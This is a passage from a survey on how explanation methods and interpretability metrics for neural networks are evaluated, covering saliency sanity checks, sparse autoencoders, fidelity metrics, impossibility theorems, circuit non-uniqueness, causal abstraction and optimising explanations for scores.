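Later studies questioned what a failure on this test means. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) used images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained different networks to recognise each one. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed this version, so the original failure may partly reflect the choice of task. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) found that the outcome also depends on how the evaluator randomises the weights.

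Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to ranking methods by how much their maps change. A common measure of change is the structural similarity of two maps A and B, which includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances within a patch of each map, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1 and C is 0.01. If the covariance is 0.5, the factor is 0.50. If one map is random noise, the expected covariance is zero and the factor is about 0.005. Low similarity counts as success, so a method that printed random dots would beat nearly every real one. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may account for some of their good results.

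A faithful map should also keep some of its structure when the upper layers are randomised. If the unchanged lower layers do not respond to a pixel, no change to the layers above can make that pixel matter, so a correct explanation gives it zero both before and after the change. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a neuron receives two equally sized groups of activations, and every activation in one group is at least five times as large as any in the other. Binder and colleagues prove that, with random weights, the chance that the stronger group contributes positively but the weaker group contributes more is at most about 6 per cent.

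They also compared the ranking with an occlusion test on 1,000 photographs. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did badly under scrambling but clearly beat three gradient-based methods under occlusion. This is weaker evidence than the argument about noise, because occlusion has problems of its own and several of the researchers had helped develop LRP.

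Binder and colleagues still accept that changing a model's behaviour should change its explanation. They recommend using the randomisation test only to check whether the explanation changes at all. The evaluator should also confirm that randomising a layer changed the model's output, because residual connections can bypass that layer. Passing the test shows little, since an explanation made of random dots would also pass.

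### Interpretability scores for untrained networks

The same control can expose a weak metric. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Pythia language models and of copies with random weights. A language model then described what activated each feature and used its description to judge which of the words marked in new text had actually activated the feature. More accurate judgements are supposed to indicate a more interpretable feature.

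The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, and differed more in small models. Heap and colleagues also ran the trained models on meaningless input, giving each word fresh random numbers every time it appeared. Scores fell nearly to chance, so the metric does detect whether a feature responds consistently to the text.

A high score for a feature's description does not show that training produced the feature. A random network still produces different activations for "dog" and "cat", so an autoencoder can find a feature for "dog" and a language model can describe it accurately. Features from the random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, while those from later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider variety. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score is not evidence that autoencoders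 have found more in trained models than in random ones. They do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder. An autoencoder's encoder decides which features are active, and its decoder assigns each feature a direction in the activations. In one version, the decoder's directions started at random, and training could move them only as long as their cosine similarity to the starting directions stayed at 0.8 or above. This autoencoder's interpretability score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained one. It also matched or beat the fully trained one on a test of editing some facts, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others.

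The decoder in this baseline could still learn a great deal. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to the start, and in the 2,304 dimensions used here, almost every direction is nearly at right angles to a random one. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the decoder completely, the editing score fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62, and the share of variance that one type of autoencoder reproduced fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Both metrics therefore detected the loss of training. A third metric, which checks how well a single feature identifies a concept such as a news topic, was 0.70 whether or not the decoder was frozen. With tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

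Their artificial data give clearer evidence. They built the data from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time and some active much more often than others. Four types of autoencoder had similar reconstruction scores, each reproducing about 71 per cent of the variance, but one recovered 43 per cent of the true directions and the others only 7 to 9 per cent.

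### Exact explanations that get imperfect scores

Evaluators can also test a metric on a model simple enough to read, just as Carmichael and Scheirer tested explanation methods on additive formulas. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, used decision trees, which apply a series of yes-or-no tests to single pixels. They trained the trees on images of circles, squares and crosses, and treated the pixels tested on the way to each prediction as the exact explanation. Since this explanation came from the tree itself, they expected every metric to give it a perfect score.

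None of the four metrics did so on average, either on 2,000 images with black backgrounds or on 2,000 with textured ones.

| Metric | Score expected | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.787 | 0.298 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.775 | 0.487 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.219 | 0.233 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86,300,000 |

Faithfulness correlation compares the total attribution of the removed pixels with the change in output, and faithfulness estimate makes the same comparison one region at a time. Region perturbation is a deletion curve for whole regions. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in output an explanation predicts and the actual change.

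Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that the metrics are too unreliable for real use, but the poor results are partly due to their answer key. The key's list of pixels is exact, but it weights each pixel by how well that pixel's test separated the training images. Suppose the first test in a tree separates the training images well, but for one image both branches lead to the same prediction. Changing the pixel it tests has no effect on the output for that image, yet the key gives the pixel a large weight. A metric is right to give a lower score to an explanation that does the same.

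A score of 1 may also be impossible, because region perturbation measures an average fall in the output, and its best possible value depends on the model. For "truly great film", even the better of the two word orders had a comprehensiveness of only 0.325. The drop in the two correlation scores on textured backgrounds is more worrying, since pixels replaced with black show up as holes against the texture. But the background was not the only difference in this comparison, because each background had its own tree and explanations.

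### Rebuilding predictions from an explanation

A control with damaged explanations needs only pairs in which one explanation is known to be worse, not a perfect set of correct explanations. In September 2026, Selbæk and Hammer published such a test, along with their own metric, in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. They argue that anyone who has a correct account of what a model does with its features should be able to work out its predictions from that account.

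Their method represents every explanation as a set of curves, one per feature, and adds up the readings:

g(x) = average prediction + c₁(x₁) + c₂(x₂) + …

Suppose a model's average house price is 300,000 euros. For one house, the curve for floor area reads +40,000 and the curve for age reads −15,000, so the rebuilt price is 325,000. The metric compares such predictions with the model's own on unseen data:

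R² = 1 − Σ (f(x) − g(x))² / Σ (f(x) − average of f)²

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always giving the average.

A partial dependence plot is already a curve, which shows the average prediction when a feature is set to the same value in every example. Accumulated local effects, a related method, instead adds up the effects of small changes in the feature. For SHAP and LIME, Selbæk and Hammer average the attributions of examples with similar feature values. They avoid training a second model to combine the curves, because that model could learn patterns missing from the explanation. The 2026 paper *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* takes a similar approach with concept-based explanations.

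Across 13 real datasets and four kinds of model, SHAP scored 0.798, accumulated local effects 0.713, partial dependence 0.702 and LIME 0.540. LIME's score rose to 0.762 when each curve could be stretched or shrunk to fit the model, so part of its deficit came from scale. The metric also misses interactions. For f = x₁ × x₂ with independent features that average zero, both partial dependence curves are correctly flat, so the predictions rebuilt from them score zero.

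Selbæk and Hammer also warn against the shortcut of adding up the SHAP values of each training example and averaging these sums over the examples nearest to a new one. The model's output determines each sum, so this only averages the model's own predictions. Random attributions with the same sums would do equally well.

### The damaged-explanation test

To test the metrics, Selbæk and Hammer added random noise to the curves, with a standard deviation of 0.5, 1 or 2 times each curve's own. In a final version, they shuffled the values along each curve, which keeps the sizes of the effects but assigns them to the wrong feature values. They then recorded how often each metric gave the intact explanation the better score, where guessing would give 0.5.

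| Metric | Average | Noise 0.5 | Noise 1 | Noise 2 | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.980 | 0.940 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| Rebuilt predictions | 0.967 | 0.932 | 0.962 | 0.981 | 0.995 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.958 | 0.957 | 0.959 | 0.961 | 0.956 |
| Infidelity | 0.738 | 0.757 | 0.887 | 0.962 | 0.347 |
| Sparseness | 0.346 | 0.368 | 0.361 | 0.364 | 0.291 |
| Complexity | 0.324 | 0.341 | 0.333 | 0.338 | 0.283 |

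Complexity and sparseness measure how far an explanation concentrates on a few features. Noise often exaggerates one feature relative to the others, which improves both scores. The two metrics may still help to judge whether an explanation is easy to read, but a benchmark that averages them with fidelity scores can rate an explanation higher after noise has damaged it.

Infidelity handled noise well but usually gave the better score to the shuffled explanation. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that it mainly responds to the size of attributions, which shuffling preserves. That would explain a result near 0.5 better than the observed 0.347.

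Max-sensitivity did well even though it does not measure fidelity. It measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, and both noise and shuffling make the curves jagged. Turning every curve upside down would reverse the explanation's meaning without changing the score, and an explanation that gave the same numbers for every input would score perfectly. A metric can therefore pass the test by detecting a side effect of the damage.

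Selbæk and Hammer do not claim that their metric is the best, since its difference from faithfulness correlation was not statistically significant. They also acknowledge that the test is structurally similar to some of the metrics. It damages curves, which their own metric uses directly, and damaging the attributions before turning them into curves might rank the metrics differently. Even so, a metric that scores shuffled explanations above intact ones is flawed.

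This kind of noise cannot be added to prose explanations. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) instead edit the language model to create pairs of faithful and unfaithful prose explanations.

### Matching changes in the model and the explanation

In *Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2025) tried to replace the many separate perturbation tests with one criterion, Generalised Explanation Faithfulness. It scores how well changes in an explanation align with changes in the model's function. Ordinary distances can misjudge both kinds of change because networks are non-linear, so a small numerical change may alter the function a lot or hardly at all. They therefore used differential geometry, the mathematics of curved spaces, to account for the shape of each space. They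 applied the criterion to language, images and tables, and to methods as different as local linear models and sparse autoencoders.

Comparing how much an explanation changes with how much the model changes should avoid rewarding random noise, because an explanation that changes completely after a tiny change in the model is badly aligned with it. But alignment may not be enough. A method that output the mirror image of the correct heat map would highlight the wrong pixels, yet its map would change exactly as much as the correct one whenever the model changed. A criterion based only on the amount of change would score both maps the same, so even a unified metric needs testing on deliberately wrong explanations.

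### Checks before trusting a ranking

A fidelity metric should give bad scores to explanations that do not depend on the model. Evaluators should test both random noise and a fixed map, because noise can score well when a metric rewards change, and a fixed map can score well when it rewards stability. If the metric is supposed to show what a network has learned, the metric should also give lower scores when the network's weights are random.

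The evaluator should first work out the best score that the exact explanation of a readable model can reach, then check that the metric gives that score. The metric should also detect several kinds of damage to the explanation, including reversed signs and attributions moved to the wrong features. Its rankings should hold under reasonable changes to the test. Deletion scores often fail this check when the replacement value changes, and circuit scores can fail in the same way.

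Passing these checks may not show that a metric can identify the better of two good explanations. Faithfulness correlation and the rebuilt-prediction score both gave the intact explanation the better score more than 96 per cent of the time. Yet when Selbæk and Hammer used them to rank partial dependence, accumulated local effects, SHAP and LIME on the same model and data, the average correlation between the two rankings was only 0.45. Swapping two adjacent methods in a ranking of four lowers a perfect correlation only to 0.8, so the two faithfulness rankings often differed substantially.

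## Theorems on what a fidelity test can settle

A better metric would not settle every disagreement between explanations. An explanation may lack the information needed to answer a user's question, and explanations that contradict each other may all pass the same test. Researchers have shown that both happen, partly by mathematical proof and partly by checking every candidate explanation of very small networks.

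### Questions that an attribution cannot answer

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) studied methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the change in output from the replacement values. It is linear if its attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of its attributions for each model.

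Suppose someone wants to know whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the output. Here are two models with a single feature:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 3x − 2x²

Both models give 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. So if the replacement value is zero, every complete method must give x an attribution of 1 in both models at x = 1. But at x = 1 the slope of f is 1 and the slope of g is 3 − 4 = −1, so a small increase in x raises f and lowers g.

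A user who sees only the attribution cannot tell the models apart. If the user answers "raises" with probability p, the answer is right for f with probability p and for g with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to one, as they would if the user ignored the attribution and guessed. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the same result can hold with many features whenever the class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily meet. The result also requires the replacement values to lie outside the region the user is asking about. If they were so close to x that the model was almost linear in between, the attribution would have the same sign as the slope.

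Otherwise, even the sign of an attribution can be misleading. The paper's examples include functions of the form axⁿ − x. For x² − x at x = 0.8, with zero as the replacement value, the attribution is 0.64 − 0.8 = −0.16, but the slope is 0.6, so a small increase in x raises the output.

The theorem describes the worst case and does not establish how often trained networks behave like g. It also doesn't show that the attributions are unfaithful, since an attribution of 1 correctly gives the change in output between x = 0 and x = 1 for both models. The mistake is using that number to predict what happens just beyond x = 1. The plain gradient is not complete, but it correctly predicts the effect of small enough changes from x = 1.

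Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. A rejected loan applicant might ask whether paying off a 2,000-euro debt would change the decision. The lender can run the model again without the debt, which is more reliable than inferring the answer from a SHAP value. For a question about many similar applicants, the lender can test a random sample. With 1,000 cases, the estimated share of decisions that change has a standard error of at most √(0.25/1000), or 1.6 percentage points. Each question needs a new experiment, and the altered inputs must still be realistic.

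A related theorem concerns features that carry nearly the same information, such as a person's height in centimetres and in inches. Two equally accurate models may rely on different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where "complete" means that it ranks every pair. A faithful ranking puts centimetres first for one model and inches first for the other, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. A ranking can therefore be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the pair unranked. A complete ranking can still be faithful to one particular model, but it may have to change when developers retrain the model, even if the accuracy stays the same.

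### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether looking inside the network removes the ambiguity. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and searched for explanations in two ways.

In one search, Méloux and colleagues started with circuits, listing the possible subsets of the network and keeping those that still computed XOR perfectly when everything else was removed. For each circuit, they then looked for every description of its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched the neurons' activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 descriptions each, or 45,543 in total.

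The other search started with two algorithms, both formulas for XOR, and looked for neurons that could hold each formula's intermediate values. Each candidate's score, called interchange-intervention accuracy, was how often the output changed as the formula predicted when activations from another input were swapped in. The MIB benchmark uses a similar score. The search found 159 ways to place the formulas in the network with perfect accuracy, including at least one for each formula.

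A circuit from another of their XOR networks shows how this can happen. It has 24 valid descriptions, including two that differ only in what the output neuron does. That neuron receives signals from two others, here called P and Q, which both descriptions read as follows:

| Inputs to the network | P | Q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

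In one description, the output neuron copies Q and ignores P; in the other, it reverses P and ignores Q. Both fit every input because P and Q always have opposite values. An experiment that changed P without changing Q could show that at least one description is wrong.

The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the one that started with algorithms. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one valid placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one description of a circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found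 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

The largest totals probably exaggerate how many truly different explanations exist, because two circuits count separately even if one is just the other plus an unnecessary connection. The result for algorithms is stronger evidence because two different formulas passed a test that changes the network's internal values, which is stricter than checking its normal outputs.

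### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation is good enough for prediction or control. They compare this to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that describe different underlying quantities but predict the same motions.

That comparison works only if the explanations agree on everything their users will use them for. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small counterexample. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Suppose an evaluator tests each circuit by setting everything outside it to zero. The circuit containing only A, the one containing only B, and the one containing both all pass. But if an engineer trusted the explanation that mentions only A and removed A to stop the network from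 outputting 1, the network would still output 1 whenever X is 1, because B would still copy X.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not help here. It rules out the circuit with both components, which is the only one that describes the whole network, and leaves a tie between A and B. No measure of simplicity can break the tie, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged.

Further experiments can tell these circuits apart. If the evaluator sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way, so only the circuit with both remains. More generally, adding experiments can never increase the number of explanations that fit perfectly. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which experiments will tell the remaining explanations apart. *The Dead Salmons of AI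 Interpretability* therefore recommends that researchers report all the explanations that fit, or at least say that others exist.

Some non-uniqueness is harmless because the explanations differ in level of detail and do not conflict. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that any circuit is a perfectly accurate description of itself, and that a shorter description may also be accurate at a coarser level of detail. Méloux and colleagues tried to exclude such cases by comparing only explanations with the same purpose and the same way of simplifying the network.

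### Evidence from language models

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) argues that the problem seen in the XOR networks, which have only a few neurons, gets worse in larger models. The number of possible circuits doubles with every added connection, and 30 connections give more than a billion. With so many combinations, some very different circuits will add up to almost the same result. If the model scores its answer well above the alternatives, such a small difference will not change the answer. The paper proves that circuits with little overlap can match the model's behaviour equally closely, but the proof does not show how often a search would find them.

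Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for alternatives in three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models answered two-step questions. For example, one question about *The Lion King* requires identifying the main character, Simba, to reach the answer, Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question that asks only for the first step, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" This made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as Simba, in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never did.

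Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse the model's preference. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident and 4 of the 13 where it was more confident, although Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results.

Simple addition could explain much of this pattern, since the neurons' effects were roughly additive. Suppose each of the 12 neurons reduces the correct answer's lead by 0.5. If the lead is 2, any five neurons can reverse it, so the 12 include two separate groups that can each do so. If the lead is 4, a reversal takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine must overlap. Two separate groups that can each change the answer are therefore not necessarily two separate mechanisms. But the result does show that knowing these 12 neurons cause the answer reveals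 little about whether all 12 are needed.

Whether different circuits count as different explanations also depends on how researchers obtain them. The circuits that Makou and colleagues found by changing the input words worked equally well on one another's data, so they may be alternative samples of one mechanism. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) instead varied seven choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. This result is more worrying for anyone who has to file a single explanation with a regulator, because its content may depend on choices that the regulator never sees.

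### When any algorithm fits any network

The algorithm search in the XOR networks assigned each value to particular neurons. Larger networks often spread a value over many neurons, so researchers train a map that first rewrites a layer's activations as a new set of variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if this map can be any reversible function φ. To replace a value, the evaluator computes

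h_new = φ⁻¹( φ(h_base) with the chosen variables taken from φ(h_source) )

where h_base and h_source are the layer's activations on two inputs, and runs the rest of the network on h_new. If the output always matches the algorithm's, the network counts as implementing the algorithm. This relationship is called causal abstraction.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable map exists for any network and any algorithm that perform the same task, if four other conditions hold. The possible inputs must be countable, as finite texts are. Different inputs must produce different activations in every layer, and every layer must have activations that lead to each possible output. The network must also have enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables. Sutter and colleagues argue that real language models come close to meeting these conditions.

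The theorem holds because a sufficiently complex map can work like a lookup table if every input produces distinct activations. It can identify the input from its activations, supply whatever value the algorithm needs, and set activations that make the network give the right output. The map then implements the algorithm, and the network may compute its answers in some other way.

The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, but Sutter and colleagues also tested networks that could not. They gave Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters random weights, which left them unable to identify indirect objects. The algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names in the sentence. With a non-linear map, interchange-intervention accuracy was 100 per cent for untrained models of every size. An untrained network also reached more than 80 per cent on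 a simpler task, which is to decide whether two pairs of objects are either both matching or both mismatched.

Powerful maps also removed the differences in accuracy between layers. In a network trained on the task with pairs, linear maps found the algorithm's variables much less accurately in the third layer than in earlier ones. Non-linear maps found them almost perfectly in every layer, so the test could no longer show where the network stored them.

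### Limiting the map

Sutter and colleagues recommend using only linear maps when there is good reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear map's accuracy rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while a complex non-linear map was almost perfect from the start. But the accuracy of linear maps was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy on the task, which suggests that they too can learn part of it. If the information may be stored non-linearly, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade off a map's complexity against its accuracy.

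It is unclear how much a linear map might miss. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) says that researchers know of no pretrained large language model that stores a variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks can. The lack of known examples is only modest evidence that linear maps are enough, because most searches have used linear methods.

The same paper, a philosophical account of what it means for a system to implement a computation, accepts the theorem of Sutter and colleagues but argues that a good explanation needs more than a map that fits. It compares the result to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who showed that if "implementing a program" is defined loosely enough, the claim that a system implements one becomes trivial. The paper adds that an explanation should predict behaviour on new inputs. For example, if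 a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by checking whether the two items in each pair are the same, that procedure should also work when arrows replace the faces, whereas a lookup table built from the original pictures would have no entries for arrows.

Results from Sutter and colleagues support this requirement. A map they tested had low accuracy on sentences with names that were not in its training data. Testing on new names can therefore expose a map that has memorised the old ones. The test is informative only if a map can pass it when the network does use the algorithm, so evaluators should also try it on networks built to follow a known program.

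Other proposals restrict the explanation itself. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) assigns each of the algorithm's variables a separate group of low-level variables, penalises maps that ignore real causal effects, and changes several variables at once to detect interactions between them. According to the paper, these measures reduce the problem but do not eliminate it.

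*Intrinsic Structure* (2026) gives conditions under which a list of features, such as those from a sparse autoencoder, would depend on the model and not on the method used to find it. The most demanding condition requires each feature's value after one more layer to be a weighted sum of the features' values before that layer. For example, if the list contains x₁ and x₂ and the next layer multiplies them, the list must also contain x₁ × x₂. It must then contain whatever the network computes from that product, so a short list will rarely meet the condition exactly.

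## Experiments that optimise for the score

Deletion scores, correlation tests and most circuit scores need only a model and an explanation. If a high score means that an explanation is correct, researchers could skip methods such as LIME and search directly for the explanation with the highest score. Zhou and Shah tried this in 2022. Others have since inflated scores by altering the model, and in 2026 researchers trained explanation methods on the scores. All of these approaches are subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people optimise for it.

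### Searching for the best-scoring explanation

Zhou and Shah call a metric solvable if someone can define an explanation as the one that maximises it and then search for that explanation. Two common metrics do not need a search, because occlusion gets the best possible score on them by definition. Occlusion scores each word by how much removing it lowers the probability of the model's answer. The first metric removes the top-ranked word and checks whether the answer changes. With two classes, no other method can change the answer more often, because occlusion's top-ranked word is the one whose removal lowers the probability most. The second metric is the rank correlation between the attributions and the effects of removing each word alone. Occlusion's attributions are those effects, so its correlation is exactly 1.

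Comprehensiveness and sufficiency have no such ready-made winner. Zhou and Shah combined them by subtracting sufficiency, where lower is better, from comprehensiveness. The original prediction f(x) then cancels out, which leaves

combined score = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [ f(the top l words alone) − f(x without the top l words) ]

where L is the number of words and l runs from 0 to L. A 19-word sentence has about 10¹⁷ possible rankings, too many to try. But each term depends only on which words are in the top l, so a program can build the ranking from the top down and keep a running total. Zhou and Shah used a standard technique called beam search:

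1. Try every word in first place and compute the term for l = 1.
2. Keep the B partial rankings with the highest totals. Zhou and Shah used B = 100.
3. Extend each of these with every word it does not yet contain, and add the next term.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rankings are complete, then take the one with the highest total.

The result is a list of ranks. The last step subtracts a constant from all of them to give negative values, where possible, to words that count against the prediction. This does not change the order.

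In the earlier example, the classifier gave "truly great film" a probability of 0.95, "great" alone 0.90 and "truly film" 0.55. Putting "great" first scores 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35, and putting "film" first scores 0.50 − 0.94 = −0.44. If "truly" alone gets 0.52 and "great film" gets 0.93, putting "truly" first scores 0.52 − 0.93 = −0.41. A search with B = 1 keeps only "great". Adding "truly" next scores 0.94 − 0.50 = 0.44, while adding "film" scores 0.93 − 0.52 = 0.41, so the final order is "great", "truly", "film". The terms for l = 0 and l = 3 cancel, and the combined score is (0.35 + 0.44)/4 = 0.1975.

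Beam search can miss the best ranking when two words matter only together, because neither improves the score until the other is in the ranking. A larger B makes this less likely. The table shows the results for the same sentiment classifier and film-review sentences as in Zhou and Shah's deletion tests.

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
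| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Plain gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

The search was also faster than LIME. With B = 1, it scored 0.697 and took 0.38 seconds per sentence, compared with 4.75 seconds for LIME. If the combined score defines a good explanation, there is little reason to use LIME.

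### How the winning explanations did on other tests

An explanation found by search might score well only because of quirks in one formula, so Zhou and Shah scored all the methods on four other metrics. Occlusion wins two of them by definition. The third is the share of words an evaluator has to remove, in order of importance, before the answer changes. The fourth starts from an empty text, restores the words from least to most important, and measures how steadily the probability rises.

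| Method | Top word changes the answer | Share removed before the answer changes (lower is better) | Single-word correlation | Steady rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 26.4% | 40.6% | 1.000 | 0.396 |
| LIME | 25.5% | 28.1% | 0.527 | 0.342 |
| Beam search | 25.0% | 25.2% | 0.438 | 0.423 |
| SHAP | 23.0% | 36.1% | 0.369 | 0.458 |
| Plain gradient | 10.5% | 54.5% | 0.162 | 0.521 |
| Random | 3.4% | 72.3% | 0.004 | 0.599 |

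Beam search came first on one metric and close to the top on two. On the last metric, random rankings beat every real method. Zhou and Shah traced this to words that count against the prediction, such as "boring" in a favourable review. A good explanation ranks these words last, so the evaluator restores them first. The probability then dips before it climbs, while a random order makes it rise fairly steadily. An earlier fix ignored words with negative attributions, but a method could then get a perfect score by giving every word except its top-ranked one a negative value. Zhou and Shah were right to discard this metric, and its fault became obvious only because they had included a random baseline.

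They also checked whether the search had exploited flukes, such as a word that has a large effect in one odd fragment and hardly any elsewhere. If it had, small changes to the ranking should sharply lower the explanation's score, so they added random noise to the ranks, with a standard deviation of up to four places. The beam-search explanations' scores fell slightly faster than the others' on some metrics but stayed competitive throughout.

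The planted cues were a harder test. Zhou and Shah gave film reviews random labels, then planted cues according to the label by inserting a word, inserting a sentence or replacing common words. They planted cues in both classes in one version and only in the positive class in the other. The table shows each method's precision, which Bastings and colleagues also used for their planted cues.

| Method | Word, both classes | Word, positive only | Sentence, both classes | Sentence, positive only | Replaced words, both classes | Replaced words, positive only |
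|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| SHAP | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Occlusion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Plain gradient | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The search was clearly ahead only when positive reviews contained an extra sentence and negative ones did not. Deleting that sentence makes a positive review look like a negative one, so the probability of the positive class falls steeply and the deletion score clearly identifies the cue. When each class has its own extra sentence, deleting it leaves a review with no cue, which the model was never trained on.

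Zhou and Shah conclude that the worries about optimising for the score are largely unfounded, and they recommend the search to practitioners. Their results show little harm, but the other metrics mostly delete words and measure how the same model's output changes. An explanation could therefore do well on all of them just by reflecting how the model reacts to damaged text. The planted cues are a more independent test, and on them the search was one of several good methods. Even the plain gradient, by far the worst real method on the combined score, beat it slightly when both classes had an inserted sentence. The rise from 0.649 to 0.720 is therefore weak evidence that the explanations became more faithful.

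### Finding the limits of a score

Searching for the best score is useful even to someone who distrusts the explanation it finds, because other scores can be compared with it. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) used beam search to find the highest and lowest deletion scores that any ranking could reach for a given model and text. On short Yelp reviews, the highest was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 is close to the maximum for the first model but poor for the second.

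The limits on the score depend on how a model spreads its reliance over the input. Suppose two linear models have four features, all equal to 1. The features contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first model, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. Removing the features one by one, largest contribution first, lowers the first model's output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1.0, an average of 0.75. The average for the second model is 0.90. Both explanations are exactly right, but the explanation of the model that relies on fewer features gets the better score.

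Edin and colleagues rescale each result:

normalised score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

After normalisation, both explanations above score 1. Across five datasets, normalising often changed which model seemed to have the most faithful explanations, but it mostly preserved the ranking of attribution methods within one model. Eleven published studies compared unnormalised scores across models, and those comparisons may need redoing. A beam size of five was enough for four of the datasets, but news articles needed 1,000. The normalised score still has every problem of deletion, because a value of 1 means only that no other ranking does better on the same test.

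### Why every score is also an explanation method

Zhou and Shah describe an equivalence between definitions and evaluations. Any solvable metric defines an explanation method, namely the search for whatever maximises it. Any explanation method d also defines a metric, such as

m(x, e) = −‖e − d(x)‖

which gives an explanation e a higher score the closer it is to d's own output. If d is LIME, then LIME wins. Nobody would accept that as proof that LIME is the most faithful method, but the single-word correlation test favours occlusion in the same way and looks more neutral because it has a different name. A researcher who adopts a deletion score has chosen a definition of importance, and high scores cannot justify that choice.

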